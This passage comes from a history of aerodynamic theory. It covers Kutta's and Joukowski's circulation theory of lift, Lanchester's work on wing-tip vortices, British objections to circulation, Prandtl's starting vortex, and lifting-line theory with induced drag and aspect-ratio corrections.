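If the suction disappears completely, only the force on the faces is left. The lift hardly changes, but the plate now has drag, with a coefficient of 2π sin²α cos α. At 5 degrees the drag is about one-eleventh of the lift. With or without the suction, the resultant force on a flat plate acts a quarter of the chord from the leading edge at every angle. Rayleigh had placed it at about a third of the chord for a plate at 5 degrees.

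### Kutta's arc and Lilienthal's measurements

Kutta had begun in 1902 with an arched plate because of measurements by the German glider pioneer Otto Lilienthal, who moved surfaces through still air on a whirling arm and measured the horizontal and vertical forces on them. In *Bird Flight as a Basis of Aviation* (Lilienthal, 1911), the English edition of his book, Lilienthal compared flat and arched surfaces of equal area, both at about 15 degrees. Unlike a flat plate, an arched surface produces lift even when its chord lies along the wind. Kutta's teacher Sebastian Finsterwalder suggested that he look for an explanation, and Kutta wrote his *Habilitation* thesis, the qualification for teaching at a German university, partly on this problem.

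Kutta replaced the wing by an infinitely long plate whose cross-section is an arc of a circle. With the chord along the wind, the flow in front of the arc is the mirror image of the flow behind it, and a single value of the circulation Γ makes the speed finite at both edges. Kutta therefore did not have to choose between the edges in 1902. The computed lift agreed fairly well with Lilienthal's measurements for slightly curved plates. Kutta printed only some of his results, in a short note. According to his later paper, his thesis also contained the general law of lift that Joukowski found independently.

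Finsterwalder urged him to take up the subject again, and in 1910 Kutta published the flow past an arc at any angle. Its lift coefficient is very nearly

C_L = 2π sin(α + γ)

where γ is the angle between the chord and a line from one end of the arc to its highest point. Lilienthal's plate rose by one-twelfth of its chord, which makes γ about 9.5 degrees, so the plate should lift like a flat one tilted 9.5 degrees more steeply. At zero incidence its lift coefficient is about 1.03.

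Kutta also calculated the speed of the air along both surfaces. When the chord is at 9.5 degrees to the wind, the air passes the middle of the arc at 1.53U above and 0.55U below. By Bernoulli's law, the suction above is then about 1.33 times ½ρU², and the extra pressure below is about 0.69 times that amount. Roughly two-thirds of the force at this point comes from the upper surface, which agrees with the pressure measurements by Eiffel and the National Physical Laboratory.

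The table gives Kutta's comparison with Lilienthal's measurements, in kilograms per square metre at a wind speed of 10 metres per second. Lilienthal's plate had a sharp front edge, so Kutta assumed there was no suction there and computed the drag accordingly. At zero incidence the theory gives no drag, but Lilienthal had measured 0.30. Kutta attributed this to skin friction and subtracted it at every angle.

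| Incidence | Lift, measured | Lift, computed | Measured as share of computed | Drag, measured, less 0.30 | Drag, computed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −6° | 1.74 | 2.29 | 76% | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| 0° | 4.96 | 6.23 | 80% | 0 | 0 |
| 3° | 7.27 | 8.18 | 89% | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| 6° | 9.08 | 10.11 | 90% | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| 9° | 10.43 | 12.00 | 87% | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| 12° | 11.08 | 13.87 | 80% | 1.21 | 1.56 |
| 15° | 11.52 | 15.70 | 73% | 1.65 | 2.44 |

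Kutta put the measured lift at 80 to 90 per cent of the computed lift for angles below 15 degrees, although the share is lower at negative angles. Theory and measurement agree best on the angle of zero lift, about −9.5 degrees in both. From 0 to 6 degrees the measured lift rises by 4.12, slightly more than the computed 3.88. From 6 to 12 degrees it rises by only 2.00, against a computed 3.76, so the real flow was already departing from the calculated one.

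The drag figures are weaker evidence. They depend on subtracting 0.30 and on assuming that all the suction was lost. Lilienthal's plates also had ends, which add drag that Kutta knew about but did not calculate. He also had to guess the temperature and altitude at which Lilienthal had worked. Lilienthal's measurements are still being studied. Massinari (2025) rebuilt the whirling arm and compared its readings with wind-tunnel tests, partly to find out how Lilienthal's way of converting forces into coefficients had affected his published numbers.

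Kutta compared his theory for flat plates with measurements by the American astronomer Samuel Langley, who had also used a whirling arm. He wrote the force per unit area as a coefficient times ρU² sin α, neglecting a factor close to 1 at small angles. The coefficient is π, or about 3.14, in Kutta's theory and 0.74 at 5 degrees in Rayleigh's. Langley's square plates gave about 1.4, while his long, narrow plates gave about 1.7 at 10 degrees and 2.3 at 5 degrees. At 5 degrees, then, the long plates, the closest thing available to a wing of infinite span, produced about three-quarters of the force in Kutta's theory and about three times the force in Rayleigh's. Kutta warned that there were few measurements at such small angles.

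### Joukowski's aerofoils

A thin plate or arc is a poor model of a wing with a thick, rounded front. In 1910 Joukowski published a family of aerofoils with a rounded nose and a single sharp edge at the rear. Kutta built on them in *Über ebene Zirkulationsströmungen nebst flugtechnischen Anwendungen* ("On plane circulating flows, with applications to flight") (Kutta, 1911) and explained how these shapes arise.

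The map is the same as before, now with the unit of length chosen so that it reads z = ζ + 1/ζ. Sharp edges can form only at the points ζ = 1 and ζ = −1, and the shape of the wing depends on how the circle lies in relation to them:

- A circle through both points, centred midway between them, becomes a flat plate.
- A circle through both points with its centre moved upwards becomes an arc.
- A circle that passes through one point and encloses the other becomes an aerofoil with one sharp edge and a rounded nose. Moving the centre along the line between the points changes its thickness, and moving it upwards arches it.
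- A circle that encloses both points becomes a smooth outline without any sharp edge.

A circle of radius 1.1 centred at −0.1, for example, passes through 1, encloses −1, and becomes a symmetrical aerofoil about 12 per cent as thick as it is long. The formula for circulation is still 4πaU sin α, but the radius is now 1.1 and the chord 4.03, so the lift coefficient is 2π sin α multiplied by 1.09, or 0.60 at 5 degrees. The rounded nose removes the infinite speed at the front, so the circulation has to remove only the one at the rear, as the Kutta condition requires. The speed is then finite everywhere.

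The aerofoils were also convenient to work with. Each point of the outline is the sum of ζ and 1/ζ, which both trace circles, so a draughtsman can construct the section by drawing two circles and adding distances. Erich Trefftz published this construction in 1913. Otto Blumenthal had lectured on the subject in the winter of 1911–12, and for his course Trefftz and Karl Toepfer computed the pressures on several typical sections. Their results appeared alongside the construction, and the American advisory committee on aeronautics later had both translated as *Pressure Distribution on Joukowski Wings* (Blumenthal and Trefftz, 1925). Within a few years of Joukowski's paper, German students were computing the pressure at any point on a realistic wing section.

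Kutta also wanted to treat biplanes, since most aeroplanes of the time were of that type. In 1902 he had already solved the case of two arcs with their chords along the wind, which required elliptic integrals and a great deal of arithmetic. His later papers extended the method to pairs of wings at an angle to the wind. In a biplane, each wing has its own circulation, so two sharp trailing edges are needed to fix the two values.

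### Wind-tunnel tests

The theory gives the pressure at every point of a Joukowski aerofoil, so a wind tunnel could test it in more detail than Lilienthal's measurements of total force allowed. In a test at Göttingen, published in 1915, Albert Betz measured the lift of a Joukowski aerofoil and the pressures around it, and compared both with the calculated values. At small angles of attack, the lift was lower than predicted but rose with the angle in much the same way, and the pressures followed the calculated curve over most of the section. The agreement was worse near the trailing edge, and it broke down at large angles, where the air separated from the upper surface.

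Betz attributed the shortfall to friction, which the theory leaves out. He also recalculated the pressures with a smaller circulation, chosen to match the measured lift. This brought the curves closer together but violated the Kutta condition. The test therefore supported the general picture of frictionless flow with some circulation around the wing more strongly than it supported the exact amount of circulation that the Kutta condition prescribes.

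Researchers at Göttingen also measured the turning effect of the air on a wing. This effect depends on where the lift acts, and designers need to know it to balance an aeroplane. *Location of Center of Pressure of Airplane Wings* compares these measurements, for various wing sections and angles, with values computed for infinite span, and reports good agreement.

Kutta had expected the theory to overestimate the lift, because all his simplifications worked in that direction. In 1911 he also suggested that some of the remaining differences might arise because a strongly arched plate, at small or negative angles, could hold a steady vortex beneath its front edge, which would alter both the lift and where it acts. He regarded the calculated flow as an approximation to a later stage, after the vortices shed by the wing have drifted far away. Prandtl, in *Applications of Modern Hydrodynamics to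 Aeronautics*, justified neglecting friction on the similarly practical ground that including it would have ruled out a mathematical treatment in all but a few simple cases.

### Small angles and sharp edges

Ignoring friction also limits the range of the theory. According to the formula 2π sin α, the lift coefficient of a flat plate keeps growing until the plate is perpendicular to the wind, where the coefficient reaches 6.3 and the stream pushes the plate sideways. Kutta thought the calculation might have some value up to 30 degrees at most, and he compared it with experiment only between −9 and 15 degrees. The theory does not account for stall, so it cannot predict a real wing's maximum lift. It also predicts no drag. Kutta could estimate the drag from lost suction only by assuming how much suction was lost.

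The method also requires a sharp trailing edge. On a smooth outline the speed is finite for every value of Γ, so the Kutta condition does not determine Γ. The trailing edge of a real wing is always slightly rounded, so applying the condition to it is an approximation, and Taha and others have looked for a more general replacement.

Designers could still use the theory to calculate the angle at which a section produces no lift, the rate at which its lift increases with angle from there, the pressures on its surface and the point where the lift acts. To judge which of two sections would make the better wing, they also needed the drag and the maximum lift, which they had to measure in a wind tunnel.

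## Lanchester's theory and the British objections to circulation

Circulation also had an English advocate in Frederick Lanchester, an engineer who ran a car company in Birmingham. He began to study flight in the early 1890s and tested his ideas on model gliders. In *Aerodynamics*, Lanchester (1907) described the flow around a wing mainly in words and diagrams. Unlike Kutta, he could not calculate the lift of a given aerofoil. But he also considered what happens at the ends of a wing, which Kutta and Joukowski had left out by treating the wing as infinitely long. He stated the chief British objection to circulation himself, before the mathematicians on the Advisory Committee had reason to think about it.

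### The supporting wave

Lanchester began with momentum. A wing that gives a downward speed v to a mass m of air every second receives an upward force of mv. If the air follows a flat plate tilted at an angle β, it leaves with a downward speed of V sin β, where V is the speed of flight. The mass depends on how deep a layer of air the plate affects. Lanchester wrote the cross-section of this layer as κ times the plate's area A, which gives a lift of

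W = ρκAV² sin β

He estimated κ from experiments in which Samuel Langley had mounted one plate above another. The plates measured 15 inches by 4, with the long side across the wind. At angles below 10 degrees, two plates 4 inches apart lifted as well as they did separately. Each plate therefore seemed to affect a layer no more than 4 inches deep, so κ could not be greater than 1. At 5 degrees this gives a lift coefficient of at most 0.17, but the measured lift was about twice as large.

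Lanchester attributed the missing half of the lift to air rising in front of the wing. When a loaded horizontal plate falls straight down, air escapes from beneath it and rises around its edges. If the plate also moves forwards, its front edge keeps meeting air that is already rising. The plate stops this upward current and then pushes the air down, and both changes of momentum help to hold the plate up.

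Lanchester worked this out for a plate of unlimited span that moves edgeways and carries an extremely small load. As the plate passes, the air goes through four stages:

1. Ahead of the plate, the air gains upward speed.
2. Between the front edge and the middle of the plate, it loses this speed again.
3. Between the middle and the rear edge, it gains downward speed.
4. Behind the plate, it loses its downward speed and comes to rest.

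To show that these changes cancel exactly, he divided the space around the plate into narrow curved tubes that follow the direction in which the plate's pressure accelerates the air. When a particle crosses a tube of width q, where the acceleration is k, its vertical speed changes by kq/V, whatever the angle of crossing. Because kq is the same all along a tube, a particle that crosses the tube where the tube points upwards, and again where it points downwards, gains and loses equal amounts of upward speed. The plate therefore leaves no moving air behind it and needs no power to stay up. Lanchester compared the flow to a wave, which carries its energy along with it, and called the flow a supporting wave.

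The wave also explained why birds' wings are arched. The front edge should dip to meet the rising air, and the rear edge should slope down with the departing air, so that the flow does not break away at either. Lanchester wrote that he had derived this shape from theory before he knew of Lilienthal's experiments or the arched sections Horatio Phillips had patented in 1884. His condition at the rear edge resembles the Kutta condition, but he used it to shape the wing, while Kutta used his to calculate the circulation.

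### Circulation and the wing tips

In other parts of the book, Lanchester connected the wave with circulation, which he called cyclic motion. He considered a moving body that pushes the fluid at right angles to its path, as a wing pushes air down, while forces from the distant boundary of the fluid balance this push. Together, the push and the balancing forces twist the fluid one way ahead of the body and the other way behind it. The fluid gains angular momentum as the body approaches and loses it as the body moves on, so the fluid near the body always has some. Because the separate elements of a perfect fluid cannot start to spin, this angular momentum must belong to a circulation around the body. Lanchester concluded that a sideways force requires circulation and, conversely, that a moving body with circulation around it experiences a sideways force. He did not give the size of the force,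 which Joukowski had published the year before.

On a wing of finite span, some air escapes around the tips from the high pressure below to the low pressure above. The air just beyond the tips is pushed upward and keeps rising after the wing has passed, while the air behind the wing keeps some of its downward motion. These motions form two vortices that trail from the tips and turn in opposite directions. Because the wing must keep producing them, it needs power even if there is no friction between the air and its surface. For the same lift, a long, narrow wing loses less energy this way. Lanchester noted that the span of a bird's wings is about 4 times their breadth in the lark and 14 or 15 times in the albatross, and he chose a ratio of 13 for his own models of 1894. He observed the vortices by moving an upside-down aerofoil through water and looking for the dimples they made in the surface.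 Prandtl later worked out how much drag the vortices cause.

The vortices also helped with a geometrical difficulty. A loop can have circulation around it only if it cannot shrink to nothing, but a loop around a wing with ends can slip off over the tip and then shrink. Lanchester suggested that the vortices extend the obstacle beyond the tips. In a frictionless atmosphere, the wing would sit in the middle of a vortex half-ring with both ends on the ground, and nothing could create or destroy such a ring. He wrote that people born into that atmosphere could glide on rings of their own, but each ring would need a special act of creation, and after its owner's death would "continue to pervade the world for all time like a disembodied spirit".

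### The limits of Lanchester's method

Lanchester drew the lines of flow for several simple cases, including a flat plate moving edgeways, a pair of plates, an elliptical cylinder and a plate near the ground. He measured the energy of the flow by counting the squares in his diagrams. In one diagram he counted 336 squares for the circulation and 384 for the stream, a total of 720, and 719.2 for the combined flow. He also trimmed a shape bounded by two lines of flow around the elliptical cylinder and obtained a wing section much like a large soaring bird's.

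In each drawing, Lanchester chose the strength of the circulation himself, because he had no rule for deriving it from the shape and angle of the wing. For a wing of finite span, he also did not know how steeply the front and rear edges should slope. He described his reasoning about the tips as good for exploring the behaviour of real fluids but "rarely capable of giving quantitative results". To calculate the best proportions for a wing and its gliding angle, he returned to the momentum formula and used plausible values for κ and other constants. His theory could therefore guide a designer, but it gave mathematicians few definite predictions to test.

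### The rejected paper and the Advisory Committee

Lanchester first presented his theory in a talk to the Birmingham Natural History and Philosophical Society in June 1894. The Physical Society of London later rejected a fuller paper, in September 1897 according to his book. He blamed the society's readers, who he thought did not know the method of calculating forces from momentum that engineers already used for propellers. In a 1939 letter printed in Cummings (2025), *Frederick W. Lanchester and Aerodynamics*, Lanchester said he had shown a draft to the physicist John Henry Poynting, a member of the Royal Society's council, hoping it might lead to a paper for that society. Poynting had advised him to try the Physical Society. Theodore von Kármán, lecturing in the 1950s, said that Lanchester had submitted the paper to the Royal Society, which sent him to the Physical Society, but the letter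 describes only an informal approach to one council member.

The accounts also differ on what the paper contained. In 1939 Lanchester claimed that it contained "the circulation theory of sustentation in flight". But in 1907 he had written that he took the argument about momentum and the supporting wave from the paper almost unchanged and added the "hydrodynamic interpretation" afterwards. The readers therefore probably saw a description of air rising in front of a wing and descending behind it, which is the motion that circulation measures, without the concept of circulation or any link to the hydrodynamics they knew from Lamb. This makes their rejection of the paper easier to understand, though it may still have been unwise.

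The book had a mixed reception. A German translation appeared in 1909. Prandtl later said in London, with Lanchester in the audience, that the treatment made "a very great demand on the reader's intuitive perceptions", and that the Göttingen group had understood it at once only because they were working on similar lines. Von Kármán thought that Lanchester's private vocabulary had put readers off. His terms included "periptery" for the air around a wing, from the Greek for "round about the wing", and "aerofoil", from the Greek for "air-leaf". Practical flyers were no more receptive than the Physical Society. Lanchester sent a lecture to Wilbur Wright, who replied in January 1909 that they differed too much in information, theory and even ideals to reach agreement by talking.

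In the same year Lanchester joined the new Advisory Committee for Aeronautics. Cummings gives Lanchester's membership as 1909 to 1920, but warns that sources disagree about many dates in his career. So Lanchester was already a member when the committee published Greenhill's long report on discontinuous flow. He also kept presenting his theory to engineers, explaining aerofoils and propellers to the Institution of Automobile Engineers in *The Flying Machine* (Lanchester, 1915). Ignorance of his work therefore cannot explain why the committee's mathematicians preferred the rival theory.

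### How circulation starts

By Kelvin's theorem, circulation cannot begin in a perfect fluid that starts from rest. Lanchester reached the same conclusion in 1907 from the energy of the flow. Around a wing of unlimited span in an unlimited fluid, any circulation, however weak, has infinite energy, and a plate moving steadily through a perfect fluid cannot supply it. He thought at first that a plate in a confined space might start some circulation while accelerating sideways, but he added in a footnote that this might well never happen in a perfect fluid. He saw no such problem in air, writing that "in any actual fluid there can be no difficulty" because a viscous fluid resists the plate at once. He also accepted that the vortices at the wing tips could not form in a perfect fluid, but he thought that viscosity made this unimportant in practice, although he had no account of how viscosity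 produces the vortices or the circulation.

According to a passage from Bloor's history that Johnson (2012) reprints, Lamb was still making "gentle fun" of circulation in his 1924 Rouse Ball Lecture by playing on the theological overtones of Kelvin's theorem. The theorem implies that circulation can never begin, so any that exists must have been there since the Creation.

Prandtl answered that viscosity starts the circulation in the boundary layer on the wing. Betz explained why in his Göttingen lecture of 1926. A small element of fluid starts to spin only if a force twists it, and pressure cannot do this because it pushes at right angles to the element's surface. Friction can, but if none of the surrounding fluid is spinning either, the frictional forces on the element are symmetrical and their twisting effects cancel. The symmetry fails at a solid wall, because the fluid touching the wall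 sticks to it. Spin therefore enters the fluid at the wall and spreads inwards, much as heat spreads into a body from its surface. Because air has low viscosity, the spin does not spread far before the flow carries it away.

When a wing starts to move, the process runs as follows:

1. At first there is no circulation. Air from below the wing turns sharply around the trailing edge and runs a short way forwards along the upper surface, as it would in a perfect fluid.
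2. The air moves very fast at the edge and then slows down, so the pressure rises steeply along its path. The slowed air of the boundary layer cannot move against this pressure, and it leaves the wing at the edge.
3. The spinning air from the layer rolls up behind the wing into a vortex, which engineers now call the starting vortex. If the wing moves from right to left, this vortex turns anticlockwise.
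4. Now consider a large loop of air that surrounded the wing before it moved and that still encloses both the wing and the vortex. The loop passes only through air that has never been in the boundary layer, so Kelvin's theorem applies to it and its circulation is still zero. The circulation around the wing must therefore be equal and opposite to that of the vortex. It is clockwise, which means that the air moves faster over the wing than beneath it.
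5. As the circulation grows, less and less air turns around the trailing edge. The wing goes on shedding spin of the same kind until the air from above and below leaves the edge smoothly, which is the Kutta condition. The vortex then stays behind while the wing flies on.

This explanation relies on Kelvin's theorem, under which the total circulation around the large loop cannot change, but two opposite circulations can appear inside it. The explanation also removes Lanchester's difficulty about infinite energy, because two equal and opposite circulations together have finite energy. Lanchester had shown this in the same chapter, but he applied the result to a wing near the ground, not to a wing and the vortex it leaves behind.

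The starting vortex soon has little effect on the wing. A flat plate of unlimited span with a chord of 2 metres, flying at 90 kilometres per hour and at an angle of 5 degrees, has a circulation of about 13.7 square metres per second according to Kutta's formula. The starting vortex has the same circulation in the opposite direction. In less than a second the wing is 20 metres away, where the vortex gives the air around the wing a downward speed of about 0.11 metres per second and reduces the wing's effective angle by a quarter of a degree. At 200 metres the reduction is a fortieth of a degree. A designer can therefore calculate the lift in steady flight without knowing how the flight began.

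Prandtl presented this account in London in 1927, in his Wilbur Wright Memorial Lecture to the Royal Aeronautical Society on the generation of vortices in fluids of small viscosity. He illustrated it with photographs of water flowing past solid bodies, which clearly show the vortex behind a wing that has just started to move. He also filmed such flows at Göttingen. DLR's *Eighty-year old film from the pioneering era of fluid mechanics* (2010) describes how he and his co-workers Tietjens and Müller set up a camera above a water channel. They shot the surviving films between 1927 and 1933, and teachers could use them from 1936. One sequence shows an aerofoil that suddenly moves forwards about one chord length.

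Schlichting, who later worked at Göttingen, recalled that boundary-layer research had stayed almost entirely within Prandtl's institute until this lecture. A British mathematician who raised the objection in 1910 or 1915 was therefore right about perfect fluids and had good reason to ask what happened in air.

### Circulation as an assumption

Critics also complained that the theory assumed the circulation it required. Southwell was still making this complaint in 1930, when he said that the theory assumed circulation "theologically".

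Taha replies that the steady equations allow flows with circulation as readily as the one without. This answers the charge of inventing circulation, but it is weaker against a critic who cares how the flow began. If a wing starts from rest in a perfect fluid, Kelvin's theorem singles out the solution without circulation. The reply also leaves the amount of circulation undetermined.

Engineers could safely assume some circulation as long as experiments such as Betz's supported the assumption. The British objections were therefore mostly about whether the theory explained lift.

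### The rule at the trailing edge

Kutta justified his choice of circulation by the behaviour of real fluids, so a mathematician could fairly object that the most important number in the theory came from outside it. Taha concedes that nobody derived the rule for choosing the circulation from first principles and that some people call it a mere mathematical device for completing the calculation. He defends it for a perfectly sharp trailing edge as the only way to avoid an infinite speed there.

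This defence is not enough on its own for a flat plate, because the leading edge is just as sharp. The equations also do not distinguish the front from the rear. Reversing every velocity in a steady perfect-fluid flow leaves the speeds, and hence the pressures, unchanged, and gives another valid flow with the same lift. If the air left the trailing edge smoothly in the original flow, it now arrives there smoothly and turns sharply around the other edge as it leaves. Real air does not behave like this, because friction is not reversible. Any rule that treats the trailing edge differently from the leading edge must therefore depend on some knowledge of friction, even if viscosity does not appear in the formula.

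Prandtl's starting vortex supplies this knowledge. At the start of the motion, viscosity sets up precisely the circulation that allows engineers to ignore viscosity afterwards. George Batchelor, a later Cambridge authority on fluid mechanics whom Taha quotes, called this a "fortunate circumstance". It makes the rule physically reasonable, but a strict critic would still have wanted a calculation of Γ from the equations of viscous flow, which the starting vortex does not provide.

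The objection also had some practical force, because no real trailing edge is perfectly sharp. According to Taha, the measured lift is often within 10 per cent of Kutta's value, but computer simulations of a Joukowski aerofoil with a slightly rounded trailing edge show a loss of about 30 per cent at an angle of only 2 degrees, which Kutta's formula does not predict. Taha and a colleague have proposed choosing the circulation that makes the total curvature of the flow as small as possible. This rule also works for rounded edges and agrees with Kutta's in the limit of a sharp one. Two other engineers, Peters and Ormiston, dispute it, and specialists still disagree about the best way to fix the circulation more than a century after Kutta's papers. Early designers could manage without an answer by testing the wing section they meant to use and correcting the calculated lift.

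### Drag and the stall

According to the circulation theory, a wing of unlimited span has no drag in a perfect fluid, and its lift keeps rising at angles where a real wing would stall. The missing drag was a less serious fault than it looked, because Lanchester had already named two sources of drag that the simple theory leaves out: the vortices from the wing tips and the friction of the air on the wing's surface. An engineer could estimate each separately and add it to the calculation.

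The stall was a more serious objection. According to the column in Flying, British researchers were preoccupied with stalling and wanted a theory that would describe an aerofoil at any angle. Taha similarly says that the Göttingen engineers sought a practical theory while Cambridge hoped for a general one, and he names Rayleigh and G. I. Taylor as leaders of the Cambridge side. Taylor was then studying the irregular motion that potential flow leaves out. In December 1914, while working at the Royal Aircraft Factory at Farnborough, he wrote the preface to *Turbulent motion in fluids* (Taylor, 1914), the essay that won him Cambridge's Adams Prize. A theory that worked only while the flow stayed attached to the wing left out the separated and turbulent air that would most interest such a researcher.

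The circulation theory also did not predict the greatest lift a wing can produce, which pilots and designers needed to know because it determines the lowest speed at which an aeroplane can fly, and therefore how fast it has to land. The theory of discontinuous flow was no better guide, since it put the greatest lift of a flat plate at about 39 degrees, far beyond the angle at which a real wing stalls.

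## Prandtl's lifting-line theory and what designers gained from it

Lanchester knew that a wing of finite span leaves vortices behind it and needs power to keep producing them, but he could not calculate how much. Kutta and Joukowski's method of calculating lift applied only to a wing of unlimited span, which has no such vortices and no drag. Between about 1909 and 1919, Ludwig Prandtl and his colleagues at Göttingen combined these ideas in what engineers now call lifting-line theory. Designers could use it to calculate the drag that results from a wing's lift, and to predict from measurements on one wing how another of different proportions would behave.

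### From a wing to a line of circulation

Prandtl replaced the wing by a straight line at right angles to the direction of flight, with air circulating around it. Let b be the span, y the distance from the middle of the wing, and Γ(y) the circulation at that point. The circulation is usually strongest near the middle, and it falls to zero at the tips, where the pressures above and below the wing become equal. The rest of the argument, as Prandtl set it out for American engineers, runs as follows:

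1. Draw a loop around the wing and slide it along the span. The circulation around the loop can change only if the loop cuts through vortices. So wherever Γ changes along the span, a vortex must leave the wing and trail behind it, with a strength equal to the change in Γ.
2. These vortices form a sheet behind the whole span. The pressures push the air outwards beneath the wing and inwards above it. Where the two streams meet at the trailing edge, they slide sideways across each other, and the sheet of vortices is another description of this sliding.
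3. The trailing vortices push the air down behind the wing and at the wing itself. Engineers call this downward speed the downwash, w. A trailing vortex begins at the wing and extends only backwards, so at a distance r it moves the air there at Γ/(4πr), half the speed around a vortex that extends without limit in both directions.
4. Each section of the wing therefore meets air that moves backwards at speed U and downwards at speed w. This reduces its angle to the wind by about w/U, and it lifts less than the same section would on an infinitely long wing.
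5. The force on each section is at right angles to the wind that the section actually meets. Because that wind slopes downwards, the force leans backwards by the angle w/U, and its backward part is a drag.

The Göttingen group named this the induced drag, because the same mathematics describes the magnetic field that an electric current induces around a wire.

Induced drag exists even in a fluid without friction. D'Alembert's result does not apply, because the trailing vortices, like Rayleigh's wake, never die away behind the wing. Every metre of flight lengthens them by a metre, and the work done against the drag becomes the kinetic energy of the air moving in them.

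### The integral equation

Adding up the contributions of all the trailing vortices gives the downwash at any point y on the wing:

w(y) = (1/4π) ∫ (dΓ/dη) dη / (y − η)

Here η runs along the span from −b/2 to b/2. The product (dΓ/dη) dη is the strength of the vortices that leave a short stretch of the wing at η, and y − η is their distance from the point y. The denominator is zero at η = y, so Prandtl left out a small gap, equally wide on both sides of y, and let it shrink. The very large contributions from the two sides then cancel.

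The lift of each section comes from the two-dimensional theory. For a flat plate Kutta's formula is Γ = πcU sin α, where c is the chord, and at small angles sin α is nearly equal to α in radians. Putting in the reduced angle gives

Γ(y) = πU c(y) [α(y) − (1/4πU) ∫ (dΓ/dη) dη / (y − η)]

The angle α(y), measured from the angle of zero lift, determines the circulation the section would have on an infinitely long wing. The integral term is w/U, the angle lost to the downwash. The factor πUc(y) converts the remaining angle into circulation. For a curved section the constant is slightly larger than π, and an engineer can measure it.

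The equation is hard to solve because the unknown Γ appears on both sides. On the left it is the circulation at a single point, but the integral involves the circulation along the whole span, so the lift of each section depends on the lift of all the others. It is much easier to start with a plausible Γ, calculate the downwash, and then work out what kind of wing would produce that circulation.

### The wing with elliptical lift

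After various attempts, the Göttingen group found a distribution of lift that gives a simple answer. If the circulation, plotted along the span, has the outline of half an ellipse, then

Γ(y) = Γ₀ √(1 − (2y/b)²)

where Γ₀ is the circulation in the middle. To find the downwash, write y as (b/2) cos φ and η as (b/2) cos θ. The circulation at η becomes Γ₀ sin θ, and the integral becomes

w = (Γ₀/2πb) ∫ cos θ dθ / (cos θ − cos φ)

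with θ running from 0 to π. The fraction equals 1 + cos φ/(cos θ − cos φ). The second part of this sum contributes nothing, because its positive and negative values cancel, so the integral is simply π. The downwash is therefore

w = Γ₀/(2b)

at every point of the wing. An untwisted wing whose chord also varies like half an ellipse produces this distribution, since all its sections then meet the wind at the same angle.

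The total lift is ρU times the area under the half-ellipse, or L = πρUbΓ₀/4. Using this to eliminate Γ₀ gives w/U = 2L/(πρU²b²). Now let S be the area of the wing, and let A, which stood for the area in earlier formulas, stand for its aspect ratio, b²/S. In terms of the lift coefficient, the angle lost to the downwash, called the induced angle, is

α_i = C_L/(πA)

in radians. The induced drag is the lift multiplied by this angle, so its coefficient is

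C_Di = C_L²/(πA)

At a lift coefficient of 0.6, a wing of aspect ratio 6 has an induced angle of 0.6/(6π), or 0.032 radians (about 1.8 degrees), and an induced drag coefficient of 0.36/(6π), or about 0.019. At an aspect ratio of 3 both values double, to about 3.6 degrees and 0.038. An infinitely long flat plate would need an angle of attack of about 5.5 degrees for this lift, while the wing of aspect ratio 6 needs about 7.3 degrees and the wing of aspect ratio 3 about 9.1.

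At a given angle, a wing of aspect ratio 6 has only three-quarters of the lift of an infinitely long one. Kutta found a similar shortfall in Langley's measurements of plates at 5 degrees, and the plates' finite length probably explains much of it.

The drag can also be written without coefficients:

D_i = L²/(½ρU²πb²)

Two wings with the same span, load and speed have the same induced drag, whatever their chords. Suppose the monoplane of the earlier examples, with 15 square metres of wing and a mass of 400 kilograms, has an aspect ratio of 6 and therefore a span of about 9.5 metres. At 90 kilometres per hour its wing must meet the wind at about 8.5 degrees instead of 6.4. Its induced drag is about 145 newtons, and overcoming this takes about 3.6 kilowatts, or 5 horsepower. At twice the speed the induced drag falls to a quarter, about 36 newtons.

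### Converting measurements from one aspect ratio to another

A real wing also has drag from friction and from the imperfect closing of the flow behind it. The Göttingen group called this the profile drag, because they found it depends on the wing's section, or profile, and hardly at all on the aspect ratio. In 1915, using good sections, they plotted the measured drag against the lift and found that the curve ran parallel to the theoretical curve for induced drag over the whole useful range. When they repeated the comparison for other aspect ratios, the difference between measured and theoretical drag at any given lift coefficient was almost the same for all of them.

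This gives a rule for converting measurements. Suppose that a wing of aspect ratio A₁ has a drag coefficient C_D1 at a certain lift coefficient and an angle α₁. A wing of the same section and aspect ratio A₂ reaches the same lift coefficient with

C_D2 = C_D1 + (C_L²/π)(1/A₂ − 1/A₁)

α₂ = α₁ + (C_L/π)(1/A₂ − 1/A₁)

with the angles in radians. If a model of aspect ratio 6 has a drag coefficient of 0.031 at a lift coefficient of 0.6, for example, 0.019 of this is induced drag and the other 0.012 is profile drag. A wing of aspect ratio 3 with the same section should have a drag coefficient of 0.050, at an angle about 1.8 degrees steeper.

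The best-known test used seven wings, with aspect ratios of 1 through 7. The Göttingen researchers measured the lift and drag of each at a range of angles, which gave seven clearly separate curves. They then used the rule to convert every measurement to an aspect ratio of 5. The table gives the theoretical corrections at a lift coefficient of 0.6.

| Aspect ratio | Induced angle | Induced drag coefficient | Change in drag coefficient on conversion to 5 |
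|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.6° | 0.016 | +0.007 |
| 6 | 1.8° | 0.019 | +0.004 |
| 5 | 2.2° | 0.023 | 0 |
| 4 | 2.7° | 0.029 | −0.006 |
| 3 | 3.6° | 0.038 | −0.015 |
| 2 | 5.5° | 0.057 | −0.034 |
| 1 | 10.9° | 0.115 | −0.092 |

After conversion, the points fell nearly onto a single curve for drag and another for angle of incidence. Prandtl reported "practically no deviations" except for the wings of aspect ratio 1 and 2. He did not quantify the remaining scatter, so the evidence is how closely the points lie together on the plot. The wing of aspect ratio 5 was the reference for the conversion and had to agree, which leaves four successful comparisons and two failures. The corrections for those four wings were still substantial, and nobody had adjusted a constant to make them fit.

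W. H. Sayers (1923), in *Vorticism in Aeronautics*, interpreted the same plots a little more cautiously. He noted one or two exceptions among the wings with aspect ratios from 1 to 3, and recommended the rule for aspect ratios above about 3. The British magazine *The Aeroplane* published his review of the theory in March and April 1923, and the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), the US government's aeronautical research body, circulated it that August.

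Sayers also explained why the conversion worked even though the calculated lift of a section was always somewhat too high. An engineer measures the lift instead of calculating it, deduces the real circulation from the measurement, and uses the theory only to find the effect of the trailing vortices. These steps don't require the Kutta condition, the rule at the trailing edge that most troubled the theory's critics. A British mathematician could therefore regard that rule as unexplained and still use the conversion formulas, provided he accepted the link between lift and circulation.

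### How the theory developed

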